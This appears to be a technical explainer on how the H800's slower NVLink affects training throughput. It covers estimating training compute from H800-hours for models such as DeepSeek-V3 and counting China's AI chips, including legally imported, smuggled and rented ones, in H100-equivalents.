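ByteDance's MFU fell from 32.5% to 27.9% because of a larger pipeline bubble, not slower communication. Jin and colleagues kept the batch at 720 sequences while adding GPUs. Each copy of the model occupied 120 GPUs in a 15-stage pipeline, so 240 GPUs held two copies and 1,440 held twelve. If each microbatch was one sequence, every pipeline had 360 microbatches in the small run and 60 in the large one. By the simple formula given earlier, the bubble then adds 4% to the time in the small run and 23% in the large one. This alone would lower MFU from 32.5%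 to 27.4%, slightly below the reported figure. When ByteDance increased the batch along with the number of GPUs, throughput grew almost in proportion.

DeepSeek's breakdown of a training step also shows how little of the shortfall from 100% has to do with waiting for data.

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward work paired | 13.95 | 70% |
| Backward work alone (gradients of activations) | 1.99 | 10% |
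| Forward work alone | 1.13 | 6% |
| Gradients of parameters alone | 0.48 | 2% |
| Pipeline bubble | 2.06 | 10% |
| Updating the parameters | 0.29 | 1% |
| Whole step | 19.93 | 100% |

Without the bubble and the update, the step would take 17.6 seconds and MFU would be 44%. So even when busy, the GPUs run at less than half their BF16 peak. The times in the first four rows may include some exposed communication, but they also reflect the 20 processing blocks reserved for communication, the steps limited by memory speed and the inefficiency of small matrix multiplications. The last two are the same on an H100.

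### DeepSeek-V3 on both chips

Nvidia's test of DeepSeek-V3 on H100s is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Tokens per second is the best measure to compare because it doesn't require counting operations.

| | DeepSeek, H800s | Nvidia, H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Sequences per update | 15,360 | 8,192 |
| Tokens per sequence | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | 8 |
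| Tensor parallelism in attention | None | Two-way |
| GPUs sharing each layer's experts | 64 | 64 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,542 | 1,412 |

The H800s were 9% faster than the H100s. The chip cannot be the reason, so differences in software and set-up must have more than made up for the H800's slower link between GPUs.

Nvidia optimised its H100 test with FP8, DeepEP and overlapped communication. It also forced the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which should help the H100s because no GPU then has to wait for one with too many tokens. Nvidia says its settings were the best it found by trial and may not be the best possible. DeepSeek had designed its model and training program to suit each other.

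The comparison therefore gives a relative throughput of 1.09, which should not be applied to other runs. It does limit how large the penalty from the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth can be in practice. For this model, the differences between two expert teams' choices had a larger effect than the bandwidth cut.

Nvidia's account of the H100 run suggests why. The experts are spread across eight servers, and with a standard communication library the traffic between servers would take nearly half of each step. The H100's faster NVLink does not speed up that traffic.

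### Chips with different balances

Jin and colleagues trained Mixtral-8×7B separately on 32 H800s, 32 A100s and 32 H20s. MFU was lower on chips with faster arithmetic, and lowest on the H800. The H800 also does the most arithmetic for each byte its NVLink can carry, but the three chips rank in the same order on arithmetic per byte of memory bandwidth, so the comparison can't separate the effect of NVLink from that of memory bandwidth.

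| Chip | BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Operations per byte of memory traffic | Operations per byte of NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 37 | 330 |
| A100 | 312 | 156 | 1,040 |
| H800 | 989 | 295 | 4,900 |
| H100 | 989 | 295 | 2,200 |

Jin and colleagues blame memory, which limits how fast tokens can be routed and rearranged. Matrix multiplication also becomes less efficient, because it too has to load its numbers from memory.

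This effect can be strong even without communication. Suppose an H800 spends half its time on matrix multiplication at full speed and half on steps limited by memory, for an MFU of 50%. An H100 would have the same MFU. On an H20, the multiplication takes 6.7 times as long, while the other steps take slightly less time because its memory is faster. Multiplication then takes up 89% of the time, so MFU is 89%.

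The ByteDance test supports the general rule that MFU falls when arithmetic throughput increases more than bandwidth, but most of the drop would probably also occur on an H100.

Faster arithmetic doesn't lower MFU if the links between GPUs improve enough, as in Nvidia's results for its newer GB200. That chip has about 2.5 times the H100's BF16 peak, yet DeepSeek-V3 reaches 1,048 TFLOP/s on it, or 42% of the peak, compared with 37% on the H100. MFU is higher because up to 72 GB200s can share one NVLink network, so the experts' traffic never has to leave it.

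### Slowing the link on purpose

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train the same model twice on the same H100s, once with NVLink limited to 400 GB/s and once without the limit. There also seems to be no published simulation comparing an H800 cluster with an equivalent H100 cluster.

*TRANSIT* (2026) similarly slowed the network between servers, lowering each adapter from 400 to 100 gigabits per second. One test used fully sharded data parallelism, which divides the parameters among the GPUs and fetches them when needed. Training on 24 GPUs was 1.5 times as fast with the full network as with the slowed one. With tensor parallelism added, training on 16 GPUs was 2.4 times as fast.

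A link a quarter as fast made training take 1.5 to 2.4 times as long, because the GPUs spend only part of their time waiting for communication. For the job with the 1.5 ratio, that part would be a sixth of the time at full speed, if none of the traffic overlapped with computation. A run that spent the same sixth of its time waiting for NVLink on H100s would take 21% longer on H800s. Using fewer GPUs also reduced the slowdown. *TRANSIT* fitted both jobs onto eight GPUs by moving some data to the servers' ordinary memory, and the ratios fell to 1.3 and 1.5.

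### Estimating the penalty from real runs

Without a direct test, the best approach is to take a measured run, work out how much data it sends over NVLink, and calculate how much longer or shorter the transfers would take on the other chip. This gives the largest possible penalty, because any extra transfer time that software overlaps with computation doesn't slow the run.

Nemotron-4 340B is a useful case because it used eight-way tensor parallelism on H100s, the method most exposed to the cut. Each GPU handled eight layers, with eight exchanges per layer over both passes. In each exchange a GPU sends seven-eighths of the activations:

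18,432 numbers × 2 bytes × 7/8 × 8 exchanges × 8 layers ≈ 2.06 MB per token

Each copy of the model processed 48 sequences of 4,096 tokens per update, so each GPU sent about 406 GB. This takes 1.1 seconds at the 370 GB/s an H100 achieves and 2.5 seconds at the H800's 160 GB/s. The 10.3-second update would take 11.7 seconds at worst on H800s, for a relative throughput of 0.88, or 0.90 at the links' nominal speeds.

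This slowdown is smaller than the 36% in the earlier tensor-parallel example. Nemotron-4 is more than twice as wide as the model in that example, so it does more arithmetic for each byte sent, and a whole run includes pipeline bubbles and other delays that are the same on both chips. A model of Llama 3 70B's width, running at 40% MFU on H100s, would have a relative throughput of 0.79 to 0.83 with no overlap between communication and computation. If software hid 70% of the communication time that could be overlapped, roughly what FLUX achieved on H800s, relative throughput would rise to between 0.91 and 0.94.

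For MoE models, the calculation can start from H800 runs. In ByteDance's run on 240 H800s, each GPU sent about 350 GB over NVLink per 21.6-second update, assuming that the backward pass and recomputation each repeat the forward pass's traffic. H100s would complete those transfers 1.2 seconds sooner. Even if none of the transfers overlapped with computation, the H800s' throughput would be 0.94 times that of H100s.

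A faster NVLink would not directly speed up DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic, because NVLink already delivers tokens faster than InfiniBand brings them. But it might free some of the 20 processing blocks that handle communication. If it freed half of them, the paired part of DeepSeek's step would take about 1.1 seconds less, again giving 0.94.

| Workload | Relative throughput (H800 ÷ H100) | Basis |
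|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, each team's own software | 1.09 | Measured, but software and set-up differ |
| Little traffic inside servers (mainly pipeline parallelism, or data parallelism with large batches) | About 1.0 | Calculated |
| MoE with narrow experts over many servers, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 0.94–1.0 | Calculated from an H800 run |
| MoE with wide experts inside one server, as in MegaScale-MoE | 0.94–1.0 | Calculated from an H800 run |
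| Very wide dense model, eight-way tensor parallelism, as in Nemotron-4 | 0.88–1.0 | Calculated from an H100 run |
| Dense model of Llama 3 70B's width, eight-way tensor parallelism, 70% of possible overlap | 0.91–0.94 | Calculated |
| The same with no overlap | 0.79–0.83 | Calculated |

ERNIE 4.5 falls between these rows. Baidu says it kept expert parallelism within each server and that each token uses eight of 64 experts. With the experts spread over eight GPUs, this sends as much data over NVLink as splitting them by tensor parallelism would, so the penalty could be closer to a dense model's if communication didn't overlap with computation. The reported utilisation of 47% suggests that Baidu overlapped most of the communication, but the figure is a best case and it is unclear how Baidu counted it.

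Each calculated row assumes the run would be designed the same way on either chip. An H100 owner could choose a different design, for example using tensor parallelism to save memory where an H800 owner would avoid it, and might gain more than the table shows. Nvidia did use tensor parallelism for DeepSeek-V3's attention, but its H100s were still slower than DeepSeek's H800s.

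## Estimating one run's compute from H800-hours

A training run's GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran, and laboratories often publish this figure. To convert H800-hours into training compute, the total number of operations in the run, an analyst also needs the chip's peak throughput and the run's MFU. The server card's peak is 989 TFLOP/s in BF16. Laboratories publish MFU less often, so the analyst may have to guess it.

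### Two formulas

One formula starts from the hardware:

operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak throughput × MFU

The other starts from the model and doesn't involve the hardware at all:

operations = tokens × operations per token

EU regulators accept both methods. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) can face stricter rules, so developers need to estimate the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose a method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The Commission counts an FP8 operation the same as a BF16 one and leaves out recomputation that only saves memory.

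DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because DeepSeek published both the hours and the tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pre-training, the main stage of training, took 2.664 million H800-hours and covered 14.8 trillion tokens. With the 250 billion operations per token used earlier:

14.8 trillion tokens × 250 billion operations per token = 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

3.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 386 TFLOP/s per GPU

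386 ÷ 989 ≈ 39% MFU

Each H800-hour therefore delivered about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. At that rate, a run would need 7.2 million H800-hours to reach the EU's threshold, or nearly five months on DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs.

The shortcut of six operations per active parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 11% less.

### Guessing from the hours alone

Multiplying DeepSeek's hours by its own MFU of 38.9% gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ again. This proves little, because Zhao and colleagues calculated that MFU from the speed in tokens and the operations per token. A fairer test uses only the chip and the hours from DeepSeek and takes the MFU from another source.

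Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for the research organisation's large database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also from Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for models from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the H800's peak. The analyst could also use ByteDance's results on H800s or Nvidia's test of DeepSeek-V3 on H100s.

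| Source of the MFU | MFU | Estimated operations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's typical range | 30–50% | 2.8–4.7 × 10²⁴ | −23% to +28% |
| Denain and Wu's range | 15–35% | 1.4–3.3 × 10²⁴ | −62% to −10% |
| ByteDance's model on H800s | 27.9–32.5% | 2.6–3.1 × 10²⁴ | −28% to −17% |
| Nvidia's H100 test of DeepSeek-V3 | 35.7% | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | −8% |

Except for the lower part of Denain and Wu's range, every estimate is within 30% of the correct figure. That is good for so little information, but DeepSeek-V3 was a large and carefully optimised run, and compute can be much harder to estimate for small models.

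An example from the European Commission suggests how hard it can be to estimate compute from GPU-hours. For a language model with one billion parameters that trained for 370,000 H100-hours, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and estimates 6.5 × 10²³ operations. At six operations per parameter per token, that would mean training on more than 100 trillion tokens, but no other language model in the Commission's list used more than 36 trillion. Either the GPUs ran far below 50% utilisation or the hours included other work.

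### When to allow for the slower link

The H800's link bandwidth affects how long a training run takes but not the number of operations it requires, so the token formula needs no correction for it. The hardware formula needs a correction only when the MFU is taken from a different chip.

An MFU measured on H800s already reflects any time the GPUs spent waiting for NVLink. Reducing DeepSeek's 38.9% by a tenth to account for the H800's slow link would count that delay twice and lower the compute estimate from 3.7 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

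If the MFU was measured on H100s, the analyst should multiply it by the H800's relative throughput for that kind of workload, which the earlier calculations put at 0.94 to 1.0 for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia's 35.7% then becomes 33.6–35.7%, and the estimate becomes 3.2–3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The correction makes this estimate slightly less accurate, but it is still sensible when nothing is known about the software.

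Denain and Wu make a much larger correction. They assume lower utilisation than usual, citing the H800's "worse memory and interconnect bandwidth" compared with the H100, although the server H800's memory is just as fast. The midpoint of their range is 25%, compared with 40% for Epoch AI's typical range. This is a cut of more than a third, whereas the slower link caused a loss of about a fifth in the worst whole-run case calculated earlier.

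Their range may still be reasonable because MoE models are hard to train efficiently on any chip. ByteDance's MFU falls within that range. The choice also doesn't undermine their main finding, that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. They use MFU to convert operations into GPU-hours and then into dollars, so a higher MFU would make the final runs cheaper and their share of spending smaller.

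### Common errors and their size

The usual mistake is to multiply a peak by an MFU that applies to a different peak. Soon after DeepSeek-V3 came out, a commenter on an internet forum multiplied 2.8 million H800-hours by an FP8 peak of 1,400 TFLOP/s and a utilisation of 40%, and got about 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about 50% too high. A utilisation of 40% is a reasonable guess for a BF16 peak, but DeepSeek's utilisation against the 1,400 TFLOP/s peak was 28%. DeepSeek got 386 TFLOP/s from each H800, slightly less than the 397–410 that Nvidia got from each H100 with Nemotron-4, but the commenter concluded that DeepSeek got 1.4 times as much compute from each H800 as most BF16 runs get from an H100.

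In an early 2025 article on DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, Epoch AI calculated an MFU of 23% by assuming PCIe cards with an FP8 peak of about 1,500 TFLOP/s. DeepSeek used SXM modules, whose FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s gives an MFU of 17%. The error doesn't affect the article's compute estimate of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which comes from tokens and parameters. But Epoch AI called the MFU "unspectacular" and asked why the run had been so expensive. Against the BF16 peak, the same speed gives an MFU of 35%, which is ordinary for a large run.

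The blog post *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* calculates an MFU of about 20% for the same run. It rounds the FP8 peak to 2,000, then reduces it to 1,700 to allow for the 20 processing blocks that DeepSeek reserved for communication. An MFU calculated this way applies only to the reduced peak.

The next table applies several such errors to DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

| Error | Result | Compared with 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
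|---|---|---|
| Using all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones | 60 × 10²⁴ | 16 times |
| Multiplying the FP8 peak by an MFU based on BF16 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | Twice |
| The forum estimate | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 53% too high |
| Using total hours instead of pre-training hours | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 4% too high |
| Subtracting 10% for the link from a measured H800 MFU | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10% too low |
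| Using the PCIe card's BF16 peak | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 24% too low |
| Multiplying the SXM card's BF16 peak by Epoch AI's 23% | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 41% too low |

The first error is the only one that would put DeepSeek-V3 over the EU's threshold. It is easy to make because the Commission's version of the six-operations formula uses a model's total parameters, but the Commission offers that formula only for some dense models.

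Comparing training runs by GPU-hours can also mislead. Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the post includes the description "~11X less compute". Zhao and colleagues' operation counts, with about 15 trillion tokens for Llama, give a compute ratio of about 10. The two ratios are close only because both laboratories got similar speeds from each GPU. ByteDance's run on 1,440 H800s did about 28% less arithmetic per GPU-hour than DeepSeek's, so a similar comparison using that run would have been much further off.

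### How an error in MFU carries through

For a fixed number of H800-hours, the estimate of total operations is proportional to MFU, so an MFU guess that is 10% too high gives a total that is 10% too high. Someone planning a run usually starts with a fixed number of operations and divides by MFU to find the hours needed. In that case, a guess that is 10% too high makes the hours about 9% too low, while a guess that is 10% too low makes them about 11% too high.

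| MFU | Operations in 2.664 million H800-hours | Days for 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations on 2,048 H800s |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (30% lower) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 77 |
| 35% (10% lower) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 60 |
| 39% | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 54 |
| 43% (10% higher) | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 49 |
| 51% (30% higher) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 42 |

These changes are relative, so a 10% error in MFU is much smaller than an error of ten percentage points. Using an MFU of 29% instead of 39%, for example, lowers the estimate by about a quarter.

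Errors in the hours multiply with errors in MFU. If the hours could be off by 20% and the MFU by 30%, the true total could be anywhere from 44% below the estimate to 56% above it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by producing answers and receiving scores for them, needs a separate MFU estimate. The GPUs spend much of their time generating text, which uses little of their arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 5–20% for this stage in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 5%, an H800-hour delivers about an eighth as many operations as in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Applying a pre-training MFU to all of a reasoning model's hours could therefore overestimate its compute several times over.

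### How Epoch AI does it

Epoch AI uses both formulas but prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware formula usually requires a guess about utilisation. For MoE models, it counts only the active parameters. Like the European Commission, it does not adjust for number format.

It then labels each estimate by how far off it might be. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate in 90% of cases, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. An estimate counts as Confident if its only unknown is a language model's MFU. DeepSeek-V3 is much better documented than that label requires, since the shortcut and the fuller count differ by only 11%.

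When a developer publishes neither hours nor tokens, Epoch AI infers compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. It overestimates compute for models that perform unusually well for the amount used, as DeepSeek's do. H800-hours are better evidence, since even Denain and Wu's lowest MFU gives a total for V3 that is off by a factor of only 2.6.

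Some people also suspected that DeepSeek had understated V3's hours, because the model scored well above Llama 3 70B, which took about twice the compute. Epoch AI found the accusation implausible. It attributed the difference to better methods and argued that the reported hours were, if anything, high for such a model. The formulas show that 2.664 million hours was enough, but they don't rule out a higher figure, because 3.5 million hours would imply an MFU of 30%, which is also normal.

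### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost is its total H800-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

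The price is an assumption, not a record of what DeepSeek paid. Denain and Wu use a range of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, at which the same hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. Lambert adds in his Interconnects article that DeepSeek used an early version of R1 to generate some of V3's training data, and that the total excludes this work too. He guesses that pre-training experiments took two to four times the reported compute. At $2 an hour, that would be another $11 million to $22 million. He puts the whole company's costs for a year nearer $500 million.

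Denain and Wu's figures suggest a similar or larger gap. Final training runs accounted for about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, the research compute behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because it relies on figures from three other companies, each with wide uncertainty.

R1's training required compute beyond that used for V3. Epoch AI estimated the cost of this additional training at about $1 million, but DeepSeek later put it at $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. Epoch AI had no published hours and had to guess how many answers the model generated at each step. It warned that its estimates would halve if the batch were half the size, which it considered quite plausible.

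## Counting China's chips in H100-equivalents

DeepSeek published its H800-hours, but no such figure exists for China as a whole. Analysts estimate how many AI chips of each type Chinese companies have, convert these counts to a common unit, usually the **H100-equivalent** (H100e), and add them up. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, calculates a chip's H100e value by dividing its peak throughput in 8-bit arithmetic, without sparsity, by the H100's.

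H100-equivalents don't account for memory bandwidth or the speed of the links between chips, so an H800 SXM counts as one full H100. An A800 counts as 0.32 of an H100, an H20 as 0.15, and a B200, from Nvidia's next generation, as 2.5.

Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit operations because it believes leading laboratories now train and run models in 8-bit formats. For most chips, a 16-bit comparison would give nearly the same ratio, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Chinese chips with patchy specifications can be an exception. According to Epoch AI's methodology page, one report lists Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.26 H100-equivalents. Other reports list it at 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would be 0.35 H100-equivalents.

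### How many H800s Nvidia sold

Nvidia has not published its H800 sales, so Epoch AI works them out from revenue:

1. It takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware.
2. It assigns part of that revenue to each chip. China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the relevant period, so Epoch AI gives the A800 and H800 together about 20% through late 2023.
3. It divides each chip's revenue by an estimated price, which for the H800 is $25,000 to $35,000.

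Epoch AI's table of quarterly sales gives these results:

| Quarter of 2023 | H800s sold | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7,397 | 5,980–9,252 |
| Second | 32,275 | 26,007–39,805 |
| Third | 56,780 | 45,740–70,293 |
| Fourth | 19,971 | 16,088–24,769 |
| Total | 116,423 | about 94,000–144,000 |

(The range for the total assumes that all four quarters are wrong in the same direction. The fourth-quarter sales presumably date from October, before the ban took effect.)

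The total depends heavily on the assumption that H800s and A800s made up 20% of Nvidia's sales. If they made up only 15%, in the same proportions, the estimate would fall to about 87,000 H800s. The split between the two chips matters less for compute. Moving $1 billion of sales from H800s to A800s would remove about 33,000 H100e and add back 26,000.

Press reports provide only a weak check on chip counts. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) reported that ByteDance had ordered about 100,000 A100s and H800s that year for around $1 billion. This works out to about $10,000 per GPU, a third of Epoch AI's price for an H800, so either nearly all the GPUs were A100s or one of the figures is wrong.

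In the July 2025 Epoch AI article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman write that Nvidia legally delivered roughly one million GPUs to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. This appears to describe large H800 sales after the US barred them in October 2023, but Epoch AI's sales table lists no H800s for 2024. It lists about 963,000 H20s, almost the whole million.

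The mix of chips greatly affects the total in H100-equivalents (H100e). A million H20s are worth about 150,000 H100e. If half of them were H800s, the total would be 575,000.

Estimates for individual companies are harder to check. In *DeepSeek Debates*, published by SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that DeepSeek has about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, out of some 50,000 Hopper GPUs that it shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. They warn against reading this as 50,000 H100s. If the other 30,000 are H20s, the total is about 24,500 H100e. DeepSeek's own papers document 2,048 H800s, about a fifth of the estimated 10,000.

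### ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article by Aqib Zakaria for a newsletter on China and technology. It adds up every route by which Chinese companies get compute and arrives at about 2.8 million H100e. (A companion article rounds the same estimate to 2.7 million.)

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
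| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 |

The legal imports include 116,423 H800s, a figure from Epoch AI, along with A100s, A800s, H20s and a few AMD chips. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese total. The count leaves out pending orders for Nvidia's H200, although a January 2026 US rule could allow exports of up to a million chips of that class, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

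Rented capacity is the largest and least certain item. It covers data centres that Chinese companies use abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, plus an allowance for unreported ones. Without it, the chips inside China come to 1.82 million H100e. The potential supply is much larger than ChinaTalk's estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the capacity commercially available to rent at about 9 million H100e, but this figure doesn't measure how much Chinese companies use.

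ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. Latency would make it hard to combine several distant sites in one run. But it is a poor reason to exclude a single large cluster abroad, because the GPUs there exchange nearly all their data with one another.

A reader commenting on the article cites an official Chinese speech, according to which the country had 1.59 million PFLOP/s of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s). If this refers to 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100e, which is fairly close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, but it equals half that if it refers to 8-bit operations.

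Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute also differ in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page lists a later estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented capacity, is 14% of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

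### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses evidence from both ends of the trade.

Allegations in US indictments and press investigations suggest that chips totalling nearly 300,000 H100e left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI reduces this figure for claims that may be false or overstated, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about 25% of smuggling has been detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e.

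The other calculation starts with the grey market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives 700,000 H100e.

The two results are close, but both have very wide ranges, and nearly nine-tenths of the alleged compute in the evidence for the first comes from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported about 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia found in its data centres. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

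Trade records add some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If smuggled chips explain the gap, and the mix of chips was like that in the Supermicro case, this route alone carried more than 170,000 H100e.

Epoch AI says that 660,000 H100e would be about a third of China's total, counting only chips physically in the country. They would be little more than a fifth of a total that includes rented capacity, such as ChinaTalk's.

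ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is lower partly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried more Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in 2025. For 2024, ChinaTalk's count is higher than Epoch AI's. It takes an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, and counts each one as a full H100. About a third of the chips in that estimate are A100s, and Epoch AI converts it to 103,000 H100e.

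### Counting workloads instead of chips

The companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by Nick Corvino, estimates how much compute China's AI services and training runs need:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services keep about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that run such services are busy about 55% of the time, so this takes 431,000 H100e.
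3. Training takes another 128,000 H100e, bringing the total to about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The article reports that the two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because the 20% in the last step rests on conversations and on figures that others have proposed. Using 30% instead gives 1.9 million, and using 10% gives 5.6 million.

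The calculation may also count some idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips "doing anything at a given moment", which already excludes chips waiting between requests or training runs. By that definition, he should divide by 20% only the compute in use, which is 237,000 H100e for services and an average of about 34,000 over the year for training. The total would then be 1.4 million, half the published figure.

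Corvino starts from the 2.788 million H800-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and adds 50% because he suspects that Chinese laboratories understate their compute, although Epoch AI found that accusation against DeepSeek implausible. This increase is far larger than any reasonable adjustment for the H800's slower link. He then estimates how many runs of various sizes Chinese organisations carry out, reaching a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. If each training chip is available for 2,336 hours a year, that requires 128,000 H100e.

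### What the slower link does to the total

If an H800 trains more slowly than an H100, counting it as a full H100 makes the total too high. The size of the error is:

error in the total = H800 share of the total × (1 − relative throughput)

For example, if H800s make up 10% of a country's compute and lose 20% of their speed to the slower link, the total is 2% too high.

In the earlier calculations, relative throughput for whole training runs ranged from about 0.8 to 1.0. The next table applies penalties of 10% and 20% to four stocks of chips.

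| Stock | Total (H100e) | H800 share | Error at 10% penalty | Error at 20% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's legal imports by the end of 2023 | 218,000 | 54% | 5.4% | 10.7% |
| All chips inside China, 2026 | 1.82 million | 6.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| The same plus rented capacity, 2026 | 2.84 million | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | 24,500 | 41% | 4.1% | 8.2% |

(The first row uses ChinaTalk's figures for A100s, A800s, H800s and AMD's MI250X. Adding the Chinese-made, smuggled and rented chips of the time would lower the H800's share. The last row assumes that DeepSeek's other 30,000 GPUs are H20s.)

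The slower link could therefore have noticeably affected an estimate of China's training capacity at the end of 2023. But a 20% penalty is close to the worst case. For an MoE model like DeepSeek-V3, the penalty is at most about 6%, which would have made the 2023 total 3% too high.

By 2026 the H800's slower link hardly affects the national total. Even a 20% penalty would remove only 23,000 H100e, while ChinaTalk's 90% range spans three million. The H800's share of the total is also falling. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e of chips in 2026, and adding those alone to ChinaTalk's count would reduce the H800's share to 3.1%.

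Other uncertainties about the H800s could be just as large. Epoch AI's table lists every H800 at 700 watts, the power rating of the SXM module, and counts each one as one H100e. An H800 PCIe card would count as 0.76 H100e. If a fifth of the H800s were PCIe cards, their combined compute would be about 5% lower. Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk subtracts chips that have failed or gone out of use. Epoch AI puts the typical life of AI chips at three to six years, and the H800s are now about three years old.

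The H800's slower link matters more in a count of training chips alone. Corvino gives H800s and smuggled Blackwells as examples of the chips in his training pool of 128,000 H100e. If H800s made up half of that pool, a 20% penalty on them would reduce the total by 10%.

### H20s and Huawei's chips

For some of China's other chips, peak throughput is a much poorer guide to performance. The clearest case is the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2023 export rule's limits on arithmetic throughput. SemiAnalysis described the chip as "perfectly straddling the line". The H20 has far less arithmetic throughput than the H100, but it has the same NVLink speed and more memory bandwidth (4 TB/s against 3.35 TB/s).

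An H20 is worth 0.15 H100s by processing speed but 1.19 by memory bandwidth, which often limits text generation. The table compares the two measures for the largest stocks of Nvidia and Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count, plus the H800.

| Chip | Number | Value by peak throughput | Total by peak throughput | Value by memory bandwidth | Total by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
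| H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 | 1.19 | 1,785,000 |
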